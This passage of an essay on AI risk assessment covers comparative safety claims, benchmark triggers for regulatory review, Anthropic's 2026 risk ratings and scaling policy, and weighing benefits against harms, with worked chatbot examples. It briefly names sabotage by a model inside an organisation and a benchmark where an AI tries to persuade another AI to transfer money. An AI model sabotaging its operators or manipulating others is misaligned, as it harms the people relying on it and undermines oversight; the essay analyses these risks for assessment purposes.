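The template also allows comparative claims, such as that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. Lee and colleagues note that many of these older systems never had a formal safety assessment. Suppose patients who search the web get harmful advice 6% of the time, and the chatbot's rate is 5%. The chatbot passes the comparison, but it still gives 500,000 harmful answers a week. A safety case should report both the comparison and the number of harmful answers.

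### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

The BIG argument and the template help people assess a model, but regulators also have to choose which models need a full assessment. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two triggers. One is high general capability. The other is a poor result on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output or behaves dangerously.

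The second trigger could catch a model of moderate general ability that readily helps with cyberattacks. Vanschoren does not settle how regulators should combine the two triggers, and the choice can greatly change how many models are selected. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are highly capable, that 10 do badly on safety benchmarks, and that four do both. A rule that requires both conditions selects four models, while a rule that requires either selects 16, including the six less capable models that do badly on safety benchmarks.

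Vanschoren suggests testing in two stages to save money. Every general-purpose model would first take cheap tests of general capability and short tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a capability threshold would then take more expensive safety tests, as would models for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis, even if they scored below it.

However, the second stage would mostly test for systemic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A medical chatbot could reach this stage because of its medical use and then undergo tests that had little to do with medicine. Regulators would need to add tests of diagnosis and dosing to find the problem they suspected.

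Safety benchmarks also vary in quality. Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage in 2025. One manipulation test has an AI try to persuade another AI to transfer money, which may be a poor measure of how well it would persuade a person. On AI Luminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models failed more than 10% of the time. That is a reason for concern about those models, but not an estimate of how often they cause harm, because the prompts are designed to provoke bad answers. Vanschoren also recommends having human testers attack the model and monitoring it after release, and suggests updating the benchmarks every six months.

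### What one laboratory assesses

Anthropic's published assessments concentrate on the worst outcomes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers four kinds of catastrophic risk and considers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally. The company rates each risk after taking its safeguards into account:

| Risk | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
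| **Sabotage by a model inside a powerful organisation** | Very low but not negligible |
| **Automated research that speeds up dangerous technologies** | Very low |
| **Help with known chemical or biological weapons** | Very low but not negligible |
| **Help with new chemical or biological weapons** | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic's approach is close to a harm-by-harm assessment. For each risk, it considers what its models can do, how they might contribute to the harm and how well its safeguards work. It does not treat Claude's many harmless uses as evidence that Claude is unlikely to help someone build a weapon.

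The report's scope excludes ordinary harms, so none of its main sections deals with wrong medical advice, biased recruitment or invented legal cases. Anthropic says its rules for users and its other research address concerns besides catastrophe. Such rules can forbid dangerous uses, but they provide no estimate of how often a permitted medical answer hurts someone. A later report, on the company's models as of July 2026, also concentrates on catastrophic risks.

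Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the policy behind these reports, says the company wants to keep them focused on the dangers it considers most important. That is a sensible reason to report on catastrophes separately, but not to leave ordinary harms without a comparable report. A provider with too many uses to assess could start with the 20 that combine the most users with the most serious consequences, publish a failure rate for each, and name the important uses it has not tested.

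### Benefits in a separate column

A risk assessment also has to account for benefits, and breadth makes it easy to mistake them for reductions in harm. Suppose two million of the chatbot's medical answers each week help somebody, for example by persuading them to see a doctor in time. This may be a good reason to keep answering medical questions, but it does not reduce the 500,000 harmful answers or help the people who received them.

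The benefits that count are those that the provider would lose by removing the risk. Suppose that it has three choices:

| Choice | Harmful medical answers a week | Helpful medical answers a week | Homework and other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer every medical question** | 500,000 | 2 million | Unchanged |
| **Refuse every medical question** | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| **Answer most, but send dose questions to a pharmacist** | 350,000 | 1.9 million | Unchanged |

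Homework help is the same in every row, so it cannot justify any of the harmful medical answers. The third choice gives up 100,000 helpful answers to avoid 150,000 harmful ones, which is probably worthwhile if a helpful answer matters about as much as a harmful one. The remaining 350,000 harmful answers still belong in the risk column.

Sometimes a provider cannot easily separate the benefit from the risk. For example, programmers and attackers both want a model to find security flaws. If no safeguard can tell the two groups apart, the provider has to weigh the whole benefit of finding flaws against the whole risk. It still cannot count the benefit of translating hotel reviews in the model's favor, because it could restrict the security work without giving up translation.

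Refusing to answer can also move a harm elsewhere. If the 10 million people with medical questions turned to a website that misled 3% of them, the second choice in the table would lead to 300,000 pieces of harmful advice instead of none. An assessor should count this harm when comparing the choices, but still report the harm that each product itself causes.

Anthropic's policy similarly distinguishes a model's absolute risk from its marginal risk, which takes into account the risks other companies' models pose anyway. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. The current version allows the company to rely partly on marginal risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises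 to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies.

Under the policy, Anthropic also assesses each threat and the overall risk first, then explains in a separate step whether the benefits justify them. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. Assessing risk first is right, but outsiders will find that benefit much harder to check than a count of patients helped, and the company is judging the value of its own survival.

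A favourable total can also obscure who bears the risk. Habli and colleagues want a safety case to show that no group bears the risk without sharing in the benefit. The chatbot's patients bear the risk but also share in the benefit. When an employer uses the same model to screen job applicants, the employer saves time and a rejected applicant may get nothing, so the hours saved do little to justify the applicant's risk.
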